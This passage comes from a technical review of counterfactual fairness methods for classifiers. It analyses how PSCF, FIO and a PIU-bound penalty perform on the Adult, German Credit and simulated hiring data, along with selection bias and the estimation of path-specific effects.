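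Suppose two values a distance d apart have similarity exp(−d²/2). If two women have H values of 0 and 2 and two men have the same values, the average similarity is 0.57 both within each group and between the groups, so the penalty is 0. If the men's values are 1 and 3, the average between the groups falls to 0.46 and the penalty is 0.22. With unlimited data, the penalty is zero only if the two distributions are identical, including their spread and shape. In the 2019 version, Chiappa also tried training an adversary to enforce independence, which gave similar but less stable results.

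### Accuracy on the Adult data

The Adult data describe 48,842 people, and the task is to predict whether each earns more than $50,000 a year. Chiappa and Gillam trained on 32,561 of them and tested on the rest. The unfair paths are the same as in the linear model, with marital status as M and education as L, but the graph also includes working class, occupation and weekly hours as a third group of mediators.

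The 2018 version trains without the penalty for 5,000 steps, then adds it with a weight of 1,000. The last column gives the MMD for the marital status variable, multiplied by 10,000.

| Training steps | Accuracy without correction | Accuracy, everyone corrected | Accuracy, only women corrected | MMD, marital status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 82.88% | 81.66% | 82.80% | 610.85 |
| 8,000 | 82.85% | 80.21% | 80.05% | 6.73 |
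| 15,000 | 82.71% | 79.41% | 80.87% | 2.97 |
| 20,000 | 80.60% | 73.98% | 76.44% | 3.19 |

Over the first 3,000 training steps with the penalty, the measured dependence fell by about 99%, and accuracy when everyone was corrected fell by 1.45 percentage points. Over the last 5,000 steps, accuracy fell another 5.4 points, but the dependence did not decrease. Chiappa and Gillam note that the final accuracy of 73.98% is no better than that of a dummy classifier, which learns nothing from the features. The distribution of the latent variable also became simpler during training, with fewer separate peaks. Chiappa and Gillam could not tell whether this simplification was a necessary result of making the groups alike or a drawback of the MMD penalty.

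For the 2019 version, Chiappa changed the latent variables and varied the penalty's weight instead, always training for 20,000 steps. Accuracy fell from 81.2% with no penalty to 73.4% at a weight of 10,000. Ordinary predictions were 82.7% accurate. At a weight of 5,000, accuracy was around 78% and the distributions for women and men looked similar, so Chiappa calls this "a fair accuracy".

In the same version, FIO's accuracy was 73.8% with almost no constraint on the mean unfair effect and 73.4% with a strict one. Nearly all of its loss in accuracy therefore comes from averaging over the mediators, which is consistent with the linear model. PSCF is about four points more accurate than FIO at a penalty weight of 5,000, but no more accurate at 10,000. At the higher weight, H may contain so little information about individuals that PSCF is also close to averaging.

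### Accuracy on the German Credit data

The German Credit data classify 1,000 loan applicants as good or bad credit risks. Chiappa and Gillam treated the direct effect of sex as unfair, along with its effect through checking account, savings and housing. They trained on 700 applicants and tested on 300. In the 2018 version, they added a penalty with a weight of 100 after 2,000 steps. Accuracy with correction was 73.67% at that point and 76.00% after both 4,000 and 8,000 steps. In the 2019 version, corrected accuracy was 76.0% at every penalty weight from 0 to 10,000, the same as without correction.

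Chiappa and Gillam conclude that mismatch is not a problem here, unlike in the Adult data, but the test can't establish that. With 300 test applicants, an accuracy of 76% has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so a drop in accuracy as large as the early one on Adult would be hard to detect. The MMD values for the three features ended between 0.013 and 0.022, far above the 0.0003 for marital status in the Adult data. The MMD formula gives values above zero in small samples even when the groups don't differ, so these values may be mostly noise, but they are not evidence of independence either.

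### What these figures leave open

Neither experiment measures the unfair effect that remains after correction. Doing so would require the true equations, which nobody knows for either dataset. The accuracy figures compare predictions with recorded incomes and credit ratings, which may themselves contain the unfair influence that PSCF is supposed to remove. A low MMD shows only that the learned H has a similar distribution in both groups. Measuring the remaining effect requires simulated data with known equations, which Chikahara and colleagues used when they re-implemented PSCF.

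Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, ran such a test for counterfactual fairness. Their method estimates a latent variable, such as a student's ability, and adjusts predictions so that both groups have the same distribution of predictions at each level of that variable. They used synthetic data, where the true latent variable is known, and corrupted it. Adding random noise unrelated to the sensitive attribute increased unfairness only mildly. Mixing in an observed feature that the attribute affects increased unfairness in proportion to the amount added, until unfairness levelled off. This supports Chiappa and Gillam's concern that information about the sensitive attribute might leak into the latent variable.

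Generali Lince and colleagues also added an MMD penalty to an autoencoder for law school data, with race as the sensitive attribute. Relative to an uncorrected predictor, the unfairness of their adjusted predictions fell from 0.29 without the penalty to 0.014 with it, while prediction error rose from 0.3% to 2.7% above the uncorrected predictor's. But they judged each version by its own estimated latent variable, so the penalty also changed how unfairness was measured. By the unpenalised latent variable, even the uncorrected predictor had an unfairness of only 0.0005. This is probably because that variable already contained much of the information about race, so comparing students with the same value of it hid most of the racial gap.

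### Identical noise, unfair scores

A calculation shows that the penalty can be zero while the unfairness remains. Take the missing term g·A·C, with half the people having A = 1 and C symmetric around zero. The inferred noise is then

U_M + g·C/2 for people with A = 1

U_M − g·C/2 for people with A = 0

Because C is symmetric, g·C/2 and −g·C/2 have the same distribution, so the inferred noise does too. No comparison of the two groups as wholes can detect a difference, however much data there is. Within a level of C, the difference is plain. With g = 0.1 and s = 2, where s is the whole effect of M on the score:

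| C | Average inferred noise, A = 1 | Average inferred noise, A = 0 | Difference | Difference × s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| −1 | −0.05 | 0.05 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The last column is exactly the unfair effect that PSCF leaves in the score. Adding H does not remove this effect. If H accounts for half of the noise's variance and the method rebuilds everyone's features from H, the unfair effect halves, but the rebuilt M also loses half of its individual information.

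The example requires groups of exactly equal size, but the result can nearly hold when the sizes differ. If one group makes up two-thirds of the people, as men do in the Adult data, the variance of the inferred noise differs between the groups by about a third of one percent, so the penalty is close to zero. Other missing terms are easier to detect. If the missing term is g·A·C² and C is normally distributed, the inferred noise is skewed in only one group, and the penalty is positive.

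The autoencoder's decoder is flexible enough to learn the term A·C, which would solve the problem. But the penalty does not favor learning the term, and leaving it out barely worsens the fit.

A better penalty would compare the noise of the two groups within levels of C. In the Adult data, that means comparing men and women of similar age and the same nationality, which requires enough of both at every combination of age range and nationality. *Learning Counterfactually Fair Models via Improved Generation with Neural Causal Models* (Kher et al., 2025) uses a similar but stricter comparison. It trains the encoder so that the features, A and inferred noise of real people have the same joint distribution as those of people the model generates from fresh noise. If C is one of the features, noise that depends on A within levels of C would make the two distributions differ.

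On synthetic insurance data and real crime data, Kher and colleagues report a better trade-off between accuracy and counterfactual fairness than an earlier method achieves. The two methods they compare use the same generated counterfactuals and differ only in how they penalise unfair predictions, so the comparison does not show how much matching the joint distribution helps.

### When the true noise depends on the sensitive attribute

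The repair assumes that the true noise is unrelated to A, so any dependence of the inferred noise on A must be an error. In *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) argue that this assumption often fails because most datasets cover only people who have been selected in some way. Law school records, for example, include only people who finished college, took the admission test and applied.

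Suppose aptitude is unrelated to sex in the general population, where half of the men and half of the women have an aptitude of 0 and the rest have 2. A person's grade equals their aptitude, plus 1 for men because of unfair treatment. All the men apply, and so do all the women with an aptitude of 2, but two-thirds of the women with an aptitude of 0 are too discouraged to apply.

| Applicants | Average aptitude | Average grade |
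|---|---|---|
| Men | 1 | 2 |
| Women | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The unfair advantage is 1, but the gap in average grades is only 0.5. A model that forces the noise (here, aptitude) to have the same average in both groups must attribute 0.5 to sex. It then subtracts 0.5 from the men's grades on average and leaves half of the unfair advantage. The MMD penalty disfavors the correct model because its noise differs between male and female applicants. Comparing the groups within levels of C would not help, because the correct model would fail that check too.

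Fawkes and colleagues give the example of a disability that halves the time a person can study. Someone who finishes college and applies to law school despite this is probably exceptional. But a model with independent noise would, on average, match such applicants with ordinary applicants who have no disability.

They also work out when independent noise is compatible with the true counterfactuals, assuming the noise is independent of A in the general population. Selection into the dataset must satisfy a kind of fairness condition. For people with any given features, the chance of being in the dataset as a woman must equal r times the chance of being in it as a man, where r is the ratio of women's to men's overall selection rates. Since a man's chance of selection is at most 1, no woman's chance exceeds r.

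The Adult data violate this condition. Women are 33% of the dataset but were 50.9% of the US population in 1994, so r is 0.475. The dataset includes everyone in the census records who met certain fixed rules, such as working more than zero hours, so a woman in the records who met them had a selection chance of 1. For the condition to hold, her chance as a man would have had to be about 2.1, which is impossible. For the German Credit data, r is 0.421, but testing the condition would require knowing how likely a woman with given finances was to appear in the bank's records. Passing the test would not show that the noise is independent, because the test can detect only some violations.

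The standard results on when a path-specific effect is identifiable (computable from the distribution of the observed data) rely on independent noise. Fawkes and colleagues conclude that the Adult experiments with both PSCF and FIO do not meet the conditions that guarantee identifiability. They show that a model with independent noise must get some counterfactuals wrong, but not by how much. Their argument treats sex as randomly assigned at birth. They do not extend it to race, which is already correlated at birth with the family's education and neighbourhood.

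One could reply that people who never applied are irrelevant, and that the right question is how an applicant would have fared if their sex had been different only when they applied. Fawkes and colleagues answer that the applicant's earlier grades would then be unchanged, so one should simply switch A in the decision rule. In path-specific terms, switching A would remove only the direct effect, and it requires no inferred noise.

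Fawkes and colleagues prove that if a predictor is counterfactually fair according to a model with independent noise, its predictions have the same distribution in both groups, a standard called demographic parity. They argue that when the independence assumption is false, this is all that counterfactual fairness under the model guarantees. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) considers a latent attribute that is correlated with A but not caused by it. In that case, a classifier can be counterfactually fair and still have very different error rates in the two groups. Making the classifier insensitive to the latent attribute brings the error rates closer together, but it also discards a difference that A did not cause.

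A more promising approach is to let some of the latent information depend on A. *CAD-VAE* (2025), a method for images, gives correlated information its own latent code and learns the relationships between attributes from data, without expert knowledge. But a correlation in a selected sample may come from an effect of A or from selection, and a fair correction should remove only the first kind. As Fawkes and colleagues note, data on the selected people alone do not determine the distribution of the noise in the whole population. In the law school example, fixing the correction would require knowing the aptitudes of the women who didn't apply as well as their number.

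## The hiring simulation with multiplicative noise

Chikahara and colleagues tested PSCF on simulated hiring data generated from equations they wrote. PSCF did badly, which they attribute to noise that multiplies another variable instead of being added. But in their equations, multiplicative noise doesn't make the usual correction wrong. The poor result is probably due more to how they drew the noise and scored PSCF.

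### The simulated applicants

The variables are those of the earlier hiring example: gender A, qualifications Q, number of children D and physical strength M. The equations are similar, but the noise in M is now multiplicative too:

A = 1 with probability 0.6, otherwise 0

Q = ⌊U_Q⌋

D = A + ⌊0.5 × Q × U_D⌋

M = 3A + 0.4 × Q × U_M

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down to a whole number. U_Q has a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 5. U_D and U_M come from normal distributions cut off below 0.1 and above 3, which before the cut have means of 2 and 3 and standard deviations of 1 and 2. The recorded hiring decision is random, and its probability depends on a score:

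score = −10 + 5A + Q + D + M

A score of 0 gives a 50% chance of being hired, and a score of 2 gives 88%. The unfair paths are A → Y and A → D → Y. The simulated applicants are not meant to be realistic. About a third have negative qualifications, and most of those have a negative number of children.

In each of 10 runs, Chikahara and colleagues generated new data, with 5,000 applicants for training and 1,000 for testing. They compared five methods:

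- their own classifier, which they train with a penalty on an upper bound on PIU;
- FIO;
- PSCF;
- an unconstrained classifier;
- a classifier that ignores the features on the unfair paths, which they call Remove.

They measured unfairness with four statistics: the mean unfair effect, the standard deviation of the conditional mean unfair effects, the upper bound on PIU, and PIU itself. For PSCF they reported only the standard deviation and PIU, because the other two statistics describe a trained classifier and PSCF uses an unfair classifier on corrected features.

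### Results and the additive control

Chikahara and colleagues plot the four statistics for each method. Their own classifier scored near zero on all four. FIO brought the mean unfair effect close to zero, but its other statistics were well above zero. PSCF "failed to reduce" the spread of the conditional means, so its measured unfairness varied a lot with applicants' features. Remove scored zero on all four. In a separate comparison, their own classifier had a PIU of 5.04%, with a standard deviation of 3.25 points across runs.

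Their classifier was about as accurate as PSCF, less accurate than FIO and more accurate than Remove. When they replaced the neural networks with logistic regression, FIO was 83.4% accurate, their method 78.2% and Remove 76.1%. They left out PSCF because it relies on neural networks.

They then ran a control in which the noise is added:

D = A + ⌊0.1 × Q⌋ + ⌊U_D⌋

M = 3A + ⌊0.4 × Q⌋ + ⌊U_M⌋

Both noise terms now have mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and the mean of U_Q is 2.5. Chikahara and colleagues found that their method and PSCF were both 72.5% accurate, compared with 80.0% for the unconstrained classifier, and that both had a PIU much closer to zero. They conclude that PSCF can make individually fair predictions only when its functional assumptions hold.

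However, the control changes the size of the noise as well as its form. The noise in the number of children has a standard deviation of about 1.9 over all applicants in the main simulation and about 0.6 in the control. The main simulation is therefore harder for any method that has to learn how D varies, whether or not the noise is additive. In addition, Chikahara and colleagues report only PIU for the control, whereas they base their criticism of PSCF in the main simulation on the spread of the conditional means.

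### Noise that multiplies qualifications

In the main simulation, U_D multiplies Q but not A, so being a man adds exactly one child, as in the simpler equation given earlier. Subtracting 1 from every man's number of children is therefore the right correction, and a regression of D on A and Q can find this effect. The regression's residuals are larger for applicants whose Q is far from zero, which violates the assumption of additive noise, but they have the same distribution for men and women with the same Q.

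The correction does go wrong if the noise multiplies A. Let D = A × U + Q, where U averages 1. An additive model then subtracts the average effect of 1 from every man. The table compares the two cases for men with Q = 2, leaving out the rounding and the factor of 0.5. D(0) is the number of children a man would have had with A = 0:

| Equation | U | Observed D | True D(0) | D after subtracting 1 | Error |
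|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D = A + U × Q | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D = A + U × Q | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| D = A + U × Q | 1.5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D = A × U + Q | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| D = A × U + Q | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| D = A × U + Q | 1.5 | 3.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

With D = A × U + Q, the error for each man is U − 1, which averages to zero. An analyst who looked at the spread of D could still notice a problem, because D would vary among equally qualified men but not among equally qualified women.

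Chikahara and colleagues write that PSCF can achieve individual-level fairness only when the data come from additive noise models. Their own simulation is a counterexample to "only", since the additive correction of D is exact there. In *Causal Inference for Scientific Discoveries and Fairness-Aware Machine Learning*, Chikahara makes the weaker claim that PSCF can do so if the data come from such models, which is consistent with the simulation. The correction requires that the effect of A on the mediator not depend on the noise.

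The version of PSCF in the test used a neural network to predict D from A, Q and a latent variable together. Such a network isn't limited to additive noise, because it can in principle learn that the latent variable has a larger effect on D when Q is large.

The path through children also contributes little to the unfairness in this simulation. Switching gender along the unfair paths changes the score by 6 points, 5 from the direct path and 1 from children. PSCF removes the direct part by fixing A at 0 in the decision. If it did only that, using the true hiring rule and leaving every man's number of children (D) uncorrected, a rough calculation from the equations gives an average unfair effect of just under 3 percentage points in the chance of being hired, compared with about 18 with no correction at all. So a correction of D would have to be much worse than leaving D uncorrected to produce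 large unfair effects.

### Drawing the noise instead of inferring it

In the appendix by Chikahara and colleagues, PSCF draws the latent variable from its general distribution, then generates a number of children from that draw, the applicant's qualifications and A = 0. It does not use the applicant's actual number of children, and it skips the usual first step of inferring each person's noise from their own features, which the worked example in *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) includes. Chikahara and colleagues kept this description when they extended the study in 2023.

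Suppose two women both have Q = 4 and M = 3, but one has five children and the other has none. Women are the baseline, so their features need no correction. If A is 0 in the score, the woman with five children has an 88% chance of being hired and the other has a 5% chance. If the method redraws the noise from its true distribution, each has a 52% chance, because it treats both as a random woman with the same qualifications and strength.

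Replacing a noise term with an independent draw gives an error about 1.4 times the term's natural spread, which is much larger than the error a slightly wrong equation would cause. On synthetic data, Guldogan and colleagues tested errors only up to the size of that spread.

But this disturbance is not unfair in the path-specific sense. The procedure uses only Q, M and random numbers. Gender can influence M, but the path through M is fair. Switching gender along the unfair paths changes none of these inputs, so the conditional mean unfair effect is exactly zero. PIU is also zero if the random numbers are the same in both worlds. By the definition that Chikahara and colleagues apply to the other classifiers, PSCF as they describe it should have scored zero, as Remove did.

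### How the test scored PSCF

PSCF did not score zero because Chikahara and colleagues used a different measure for it. They made one prediction with the learned equations and another with the true equations, both with A = 0 on the unfair paths, and counted how often the two differed:

| Method | First decision | Second decision |
|---|---|---|
| Other classifiers | A = 0 on every path | A = 1 on the unfair paths only |
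| PSCF | Learned equations, A = 0 on the unfair paths | True equations, A = 0 on the unfair paths |

They argue that this captures the unfairness due to errors in the learned model. A method that always made the same decisions as a perfectly fair procedure would be fair, but a method can make different decisions without being unfair. Suppose the learned equation gives everyone one child too many. Some applicants near the hiring threshold would be hired who otherwise would not be, and each would count as a case of individual unfairness, although gender made no difference. Errors in the learned hiring rule also count as unfairness, but the other classifiers aren't penalized for differing from the true hiring rule.

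The measure also counts random differences as unfairness. PSCF averages five random yes/no predictions, and the appendix does not mention using the same random draws for the learned and the true equations. If the draws differed, then even if PSCF had learned every equation perfectly, the two averages for an applicant with Q = 4 and M = 3 would fall on different sides of one half about 50% of the time. Over all applicants in the simulation, a rough calculation gives a disagreement of about 5%, close to the 5.04% that Chikahara and colleagues report for their own classifier under the ordinary definition. These estimates assume that they rounded each average to yes or no. If they compared the averages directly, 0.4 and 0.6 would count as different, and a perfect model would score much worse.

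Chance disagreement alone does not explain why PSCF did well in the control, because a perfect model would also score about 5% there after rounding. Other errors must have been larger in the main simulation. The network may have mislearned how the spread of D depends on Q. Before rounding, the noise in D has a standard deviation of 0.7 for applicants with Q = 2 and 3.5 for those with Q = 10. If the network learned a more constant spread, it would generate too much variation for the first group and too little for the second. Its decisions would then differ from those made with the true equations by an amount that depends on Q, much as Chikahara and colleagues describe. If the noise were inferred instead, a wrong spread would not matter in this simulation as long as the network had learned that being a man adds one child.

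The spread of the conditional means has problems of its own. To compute it, Chikahara and colleagues group test applicants with identical features, find the share of changed decisions in each group and take the standard deviation of these shares. (The printed formula sums the deviations without squaring them, which would always give zero, so it presumably contains a misprint.) But strength is continuous in the main simulation, so almost no two applicants have identical features. The exceptions are the 8% or so with Q = 0, who form one group of women and one of men. If nearly every group contains a single person, its share is either 0 or 1, and the standard deviation is approximately

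√(PIU × (1 − PIU))

The statistic then provides almost no information beyond PIU, and it makes small values look large. A PIU of 5% gives a spread of 0.22. By this formula, Chikahara and colleagues' own classifier would also have a spread of about 0.22, yet they describe all its statistics as close to zero. They may have grouped applicants of similar strength, but they don't mention this in the appendix.

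In another simulation in the same paper, only the direct path is unfair, and Chikahara and colleagues report that PSCF's unfair effects are exactly zero because it fixes A at 0 for everyone. This reasoning uses the ordinary definition. If they had again compared the learned and true equations, any error in the learned hiring rule would have counted against PSCF.

### What the simulation can support

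The result is weak evidence that non-additive noise makes PSCF fail, because the noise in the simulation leaves the effect of gender on children the same for everyone, and the version of PSCF in the appendix cannot pass on unfair influence through children. The result better supports the conclusion that PSCF's learned equations led to different decisions from the true ones. These differences matter to an employer who wants accurate decisions, and they could matter for fairness in a version of PSCF that infers the noise. But the test does not show that the differences depended on gender.

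The appendix may not match the code. If the code inferred each applicant's noise, the method could still leave some unfair influence in the features, for example if its latent variable depended on gender. PSCF's penalty is meant to prevent that, but Chikahara and colleagues chose its weight from values between 0 and 2, far below the 1,000 that Chiappa and Gillam used on the Adult data. These weights may not be directly comparable, since they depend on how each program scales its loss. Using five predictions per applicant, instead of averaging several hundred as the original method does, would also have made the decisions noisier. Either choice could make PSCF look worse than it is for reasons unrelated to additive noise.

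Violating the additive-noise assumption does not always ruin counterfactual predictions. *CAFE* (2026) introduces a predictor that assumes additive noise and tests it on three datasets with binary or categorical variables, whose causes change the probability of each category. The predictor had the lowest error on all three, beating a baseline that reuses the observed outcome. On one dataset, four rival methods did worse than that baseline. The tests measure only accuracy, so they cannot show how much unfair influence would remain after a correction.

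No one appears to have re-run the hiring comparison with inferred noise and the same measure for every method. A more informative version would use an equation such as D = A × U + Q, in which the noise changes the effect of gender. Researchers would infer each applicant's noise from the applicant's record, switch gender along the unfair paths in the true equations, and pass the resulting features through all of PSCF, including the correction. Any change in the decision would then be an unfair effect in the ordinary sense. The additive control would need the same amount of variation in D to separate the effect of the noise's form from that of its size.

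## Training a classifier without structural equations

PSCF needs structural equations to correct each person's features. Two other methods avoid them by controlling two numbers: a, the share of people accepted under Y₀ (A = 0 on every path), and b, the share accepted under Y₁ (A = 1 on the unfair paths only). Neither method has to reuse a person's noise values in a counterfactual. FIO keeps b − a, the mean unfair effect, close to zero. The method of Chikahara and colleagues uses a and b to limit PIU, but a strong guarantee requires both numbers to be close to 0% or both close to 100%.

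### Constraining the mean unfair effect

In *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, Nabi and Shpitser (2017) fit their models by maximum likelihood while keeping the estimated unfair effect between two chosen limits. They treat the result as a "fair world" that is as close as possible to the real one. New applicants still come from the real world, so the method uses only the features whose distribution the constraint doesn't change, and averages over the others. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) also discusses this mismatch between the fair world and the real one.

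On the Adult data, Nabi and Shpitser found that being male multiplied the odds of a high income by 3.16 through the unfair paths. Constraining this ratio to between 0.95 and 1.05 lowered accuracy from 82% to 72%. About 76% of the people in the dataset earn $50,000 or less, so predicting a low income for everyone would have been more accurate. Accuracy fell less on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants in Florida, where they treated only the direct effect of race on predicted reoffending as unfair. The constraint lowered it from 67.8% to 66.4%, while leaving race out lowered it to 64.0%.

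More recent work replaces the constrained fitting with a formula. Nabi, Hejazi and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical learning for constrained functional parameters in infinite-dimensional models*, show that one can often compute the best fair predictor directly from an ordinary predictor and a few other estimates. Nabi and Benkeser (2024), in *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints*, derive the formula for path-specific effects. For squared error it is

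fair prediction = ordinary prediction − Θ × D / E[D²]

Here Θ is the mean unfair effect of the ordinary prediction, and D is a weight that depends on a person's features and is positive for A = 1 and negative for A = 0. The mean unfair effect of any predictor f equals E[D × f]. The subtracted term has a mean unfair effect of exactly Θ, so subtracting it from the ordinary prediction leaves a mean unfair effect of zero.

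D is largest for people whose value of A is rare given their other features, so the correction falls mostly on them. Nabi and Benkeser give an example with one feature X, spread evenly from −2 to 2, and no mediators. The chance of A = 1 rises with X, and the ordinary prediction is 0.5 + 0.2X + 0.75A, so A is worth 0.75 to everyone. Applying their formula gives:

| X | Share with A = 1 | Change for A = 1 | Change for A = 0 | Effect of A after correction |
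|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | −1.12 | +0.15 | −0.52 |
| 0 | 50% | −0.27 | +0.27 | +0.22 |
| 2 | 88% | −0.15 | +1.12 | −0.52 |

The effect of A now averages zero over all values of X, but it favours one group in the middle of the range and the other group at both ends. This happens although no model is wrong, because it is the most accurate way to satisfy a constraint on the average. Nabi and Benkeser acknowledge that such corrections burden some groups more than others, and suggest that constraints within levels of the features may sometimes be more suitable.

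### An upper bound on PIU

Chikahara and colleagues want to limit the share of people whose decision would change, which a and b do not determine. If both are 50%, the same half of the population might be accepted in each world, for a PIU of 0, or opposite halves might be, for a PIU of 1. But a and b do limit how high PIU can be:

PIU ≤ 2 × [a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)]

The expression in brackets is the chance that the two decisions would differ if they were independent. The bound means that dependence between them can at most double this chance.

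To prove it, split PIU into two groups. The people rejected in the first world and accepted in the second can make up at most b of the population, and also at most 1 − a. Those accepted in the first world and rejected in the second can make up at most a, and also at most 1 − b. Swapping a with b, or acceptance with rejection, changes neither the sum of these limits nor the right-hand side of the bound. We can therefore assume that a ≤ b and a + b ≤ 1. The smaller limits are then b and a, so PIU is at most a + b. It remains to show that a + b is at most 2a + 2b − 4ab, or equivalently that a + b − 4ab is not negative. Since 4ab = (a + b)² − (a − b)²,

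a + b − 4ab = (a + b)(1 − a − b) + (a − b)²

and neither term on the right can be negative.

Chikahara and colleagues train a classifier to minimise its prediction error plus λ × [a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)], where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero only if a and b are both 0 or both 1, whereas FIO's constraint is satisfied whenever a = b, even when both are 0.5 and PIU could take any value.

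### The price of a guarantee

If a = b, the bound equals 4a(1 − a). The table shows how low the acceptance rate must be to guarantee a given PIU. A rate equally close to 100% gives the same guarantee. The last column uses the limit a + b from the proof, which is the best possible because some pairs of decisions reach it.

| Guaranteed maximum PIU | Acceptance rate, Chikahara and colleagues' bound | Acceptance rate, best possible bound |
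|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 14.6% | 25% |
| 0.10 | 2.6% | 5% |
| 0.05 | 1.3% | 2.5% |
| 0.01 | 0.25% | 0.5% |

A tighter bound would therefore help only a little. The main problem is that a and b contain no information about which people are accepted. A rule that hires on qualifications alone has a PIU of 0, but if it hires half of all applicants, the bound is 1, which is uninformative. For the same reason, the bound for Remove, which Chikahara and colleagues report as zero, can be near zero only if that classifier accepts almost no one or almost everyone.

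The penalty can also discourage helping the disadvantaged group. Suppose a is 20% and b is 30%, so the penalty before multiplying by λ is 0.38. Lowering b to 20% reduces it to 0.32, but raising a to 30% instead increases it to 0.42. When both rates are below a half, rejecting more people in either world reduces the penalty.

The rates of 0.25% or 99.75% apply to the hypothetical worlds, in which everyone has the strength they would have had as a woman. If the noise is unrelated to gender, a is also the actual acceptance rate for women, so the classifier must reject or accept nearly all women. It may still accept men at a different rate because of their greater strength, since the path through strength is fair.

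The accuracy figures suggest that the classifiers trained on real data were close to constant. Chikahara and colleagues tested on 10,870 people from the Adult data and 100 from the German Credit data:

| Method | Adult | German Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 83.2% | 81% |
| FIO | 81.2% | 78% |
| Chikahara and colleagues | 75.2% | 75% |
| Remove | 74.7% | 73% |
| PSCF | 73.4% | 76% |
| Same prediction for everyone | about 75.2% | about 70% |

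The last row is the share of the more common class, which is the accuracy of a constant prediction. For Adult, it is calculated from the 45,222 people with complete records, because the 44,871 people in the comparison appear to be nearly the same set. The penalised classifier's accuracy on Adult matches this share to the first decimal place. A simpler version based on logistic regression also scored 75.2%. On German Credit, the classifier does five points better than a constant prediction, but with 100 test applicants the standard error is more than four points.

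FIO does much better here than the 72% that Nabi and Shpitser reported on Adult. This is probably because Chikahara and colleagues applied FIO's constraint to a neural network that uses all of a person's features, whereas the original method averages over the mediators.

Chikahara and colleagues argue that their bound is tight enough in practice. In the hiring simulation, where the true equations are known, they trained an "oracle" classifier with the true PIU as its penalty and the same λ. It was 78.7% accurate with a PIU of 2.6%. Their own method had a similar accuracy but a PIU of 5.0%, so penalizing the bound instead of the true PIU made the classifier less fair. The bound can also be far above the true PIU. About 47% of the simulated applicants are hired, so a classifier with this accuracy must accept at least a quarter of them. If it accepted a quarter in both hypothetical worlds, the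 bound would guarantee only a PIU below 75%. The penalty can therefore be useful even when the guarantee is weak, but on real data no one can compute the true PIU to check.

They describe the bound itself as close to zero in this simulation too. Given the accuracy, that would mean the classifier rejected almost all women and accepted at least two-fifths of the men. Under their definition, this would be fair if the men were accepted because of their strength.

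### Estimating the two rates

To estimate a and b, Chikahara and colleagues use weighted averages of the classifier's own decisions. For a, they average over women, giving each a weight of 1 / P(A = 0 | q), where q is her qualifications. This makes the women represent applicants of both genders. For b, they average over men, with the weight

[1 / P(A = 1 | q)] × [P(m | A = 0, q, d) / P(m | A = 1, q, d)]

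where d is the man's number of children and m is his strength. The first factor makes the men represent all applicants. The second gives more weight to men whose strength is typical of women, because strength must stay at its female level in this hypothetical world.

Estimating the second factor directly would require a model of strength. Bayes' theorem turns it into

[P(A = 1 | q, d) × P(A = 0 | q, d, m)] / [P(A = 0 | q, d) × P(A = 1 | q, d, m)]

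so the method needs only models that predict gender, from q alone, from q and d, and from all three features. It avoids equations for children and strength, but the weights can be sensitive to errors in these models. Suppose the three predicted chances that an applicant is a man are 60%, 75% and 90%. His weight is then 0.56. If the last model gives 95% instead of 90%, his weight falls to 0.26.

The weights also require both genders to occur at every combination of features, which is not the case in the hiring simulation. Men get 3 extra points of strength, while the part of strength that comes from qualifications varies by less than 3 points when Q is between −2 and 2. In that range, which covers about 37% of applicants, every man is stronger than every equally qualified woman. Weights based on the true probabilities are zero for these men, so the estimate of b leaves out this part of the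 population. For a classifier that accepts everyone, b is 1, but the weighted average would be less than 0.63. Underestimating b can make the bound look lower than it is.

### Why averages tolerate errors better

A second model can make an estimated average much less sensitive to errors in the first. Take the estimate of a at one level of qualifications. Let r be the true acceptance rate for women and π the true share of applicants who are women, with estimates r̂ and π̂. A combined estimator starts from r̂. It then adds, for each woman, the difference between her actual decision and r̂, divided by π̂, and averages over all applicants. Its expected value is r̂ + (π/π̂)(r − r̂), so its bias is

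(r̂ − r) × (1 − π/π̂)

This is a product of two errors, and it vanishes if either model is right. Suppose r is 0.5 and r̂ is 0.55, while π is 0.36 and π̂ is 0.40:

| Estimator | Estimate of a | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance model only | 0.550 | +10% |
| Weights only | 0.450 | −10% |
| Combined | 0.505 | +1% |

Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser (2012), in *Semiparametric theory for causal mediation analysis*, extended this idea to direct and indirect effects. Their estimator combines models of the outcome, the mediator and the attribute whose effect is in question. With enough data it gives the right answer if any two of the three are correct, and the analyst doesn't have to know which two. They compared it with three simpler estimators, each using a different pair of models, on 1,000 simulated samples of 600 people. The average errors in the estimated direct effect were:

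| Model that is wrong | Outcome and mediator models | Outcome and attribute models | Mediator and attribute models | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Outcome | −0.500 | −0.500 | 0.0001 | 0.004 |
| Mediator | 0.038 | 0.008 | −0.054 | 0.003 |
| Attribute | 0.003 | 0.027 | 0.059 | 0.004 |

Nabi and Benkeser construct similar estimators for path-specific effects with two mediators. Two other papers show the same structure in more complicated settings. *A case study of causal mediation using Bayesian nonparametrics and semiparametric corrections* (2026) derives a bias in which every term multiplies at least two errors. *Inference for Causal Path-Specific Effects in Longitudinal Studies with Repeated Treatments* (2026) covers repeated treatments and several mediators, and each term in the bias again contains errors from two distinct models. Those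 terms also contain inverse probabilities, so the products may not be small when one group is rare at some combinations of features.

The correction of one person's features has no similar protection, so it contains the full error in PSCF's estimate of the effect of gender. The combined estimator can correct an average because it compares predictions with what happened to real people in the relevant group, but one man's counterfactual features can't be compared with anything observed.

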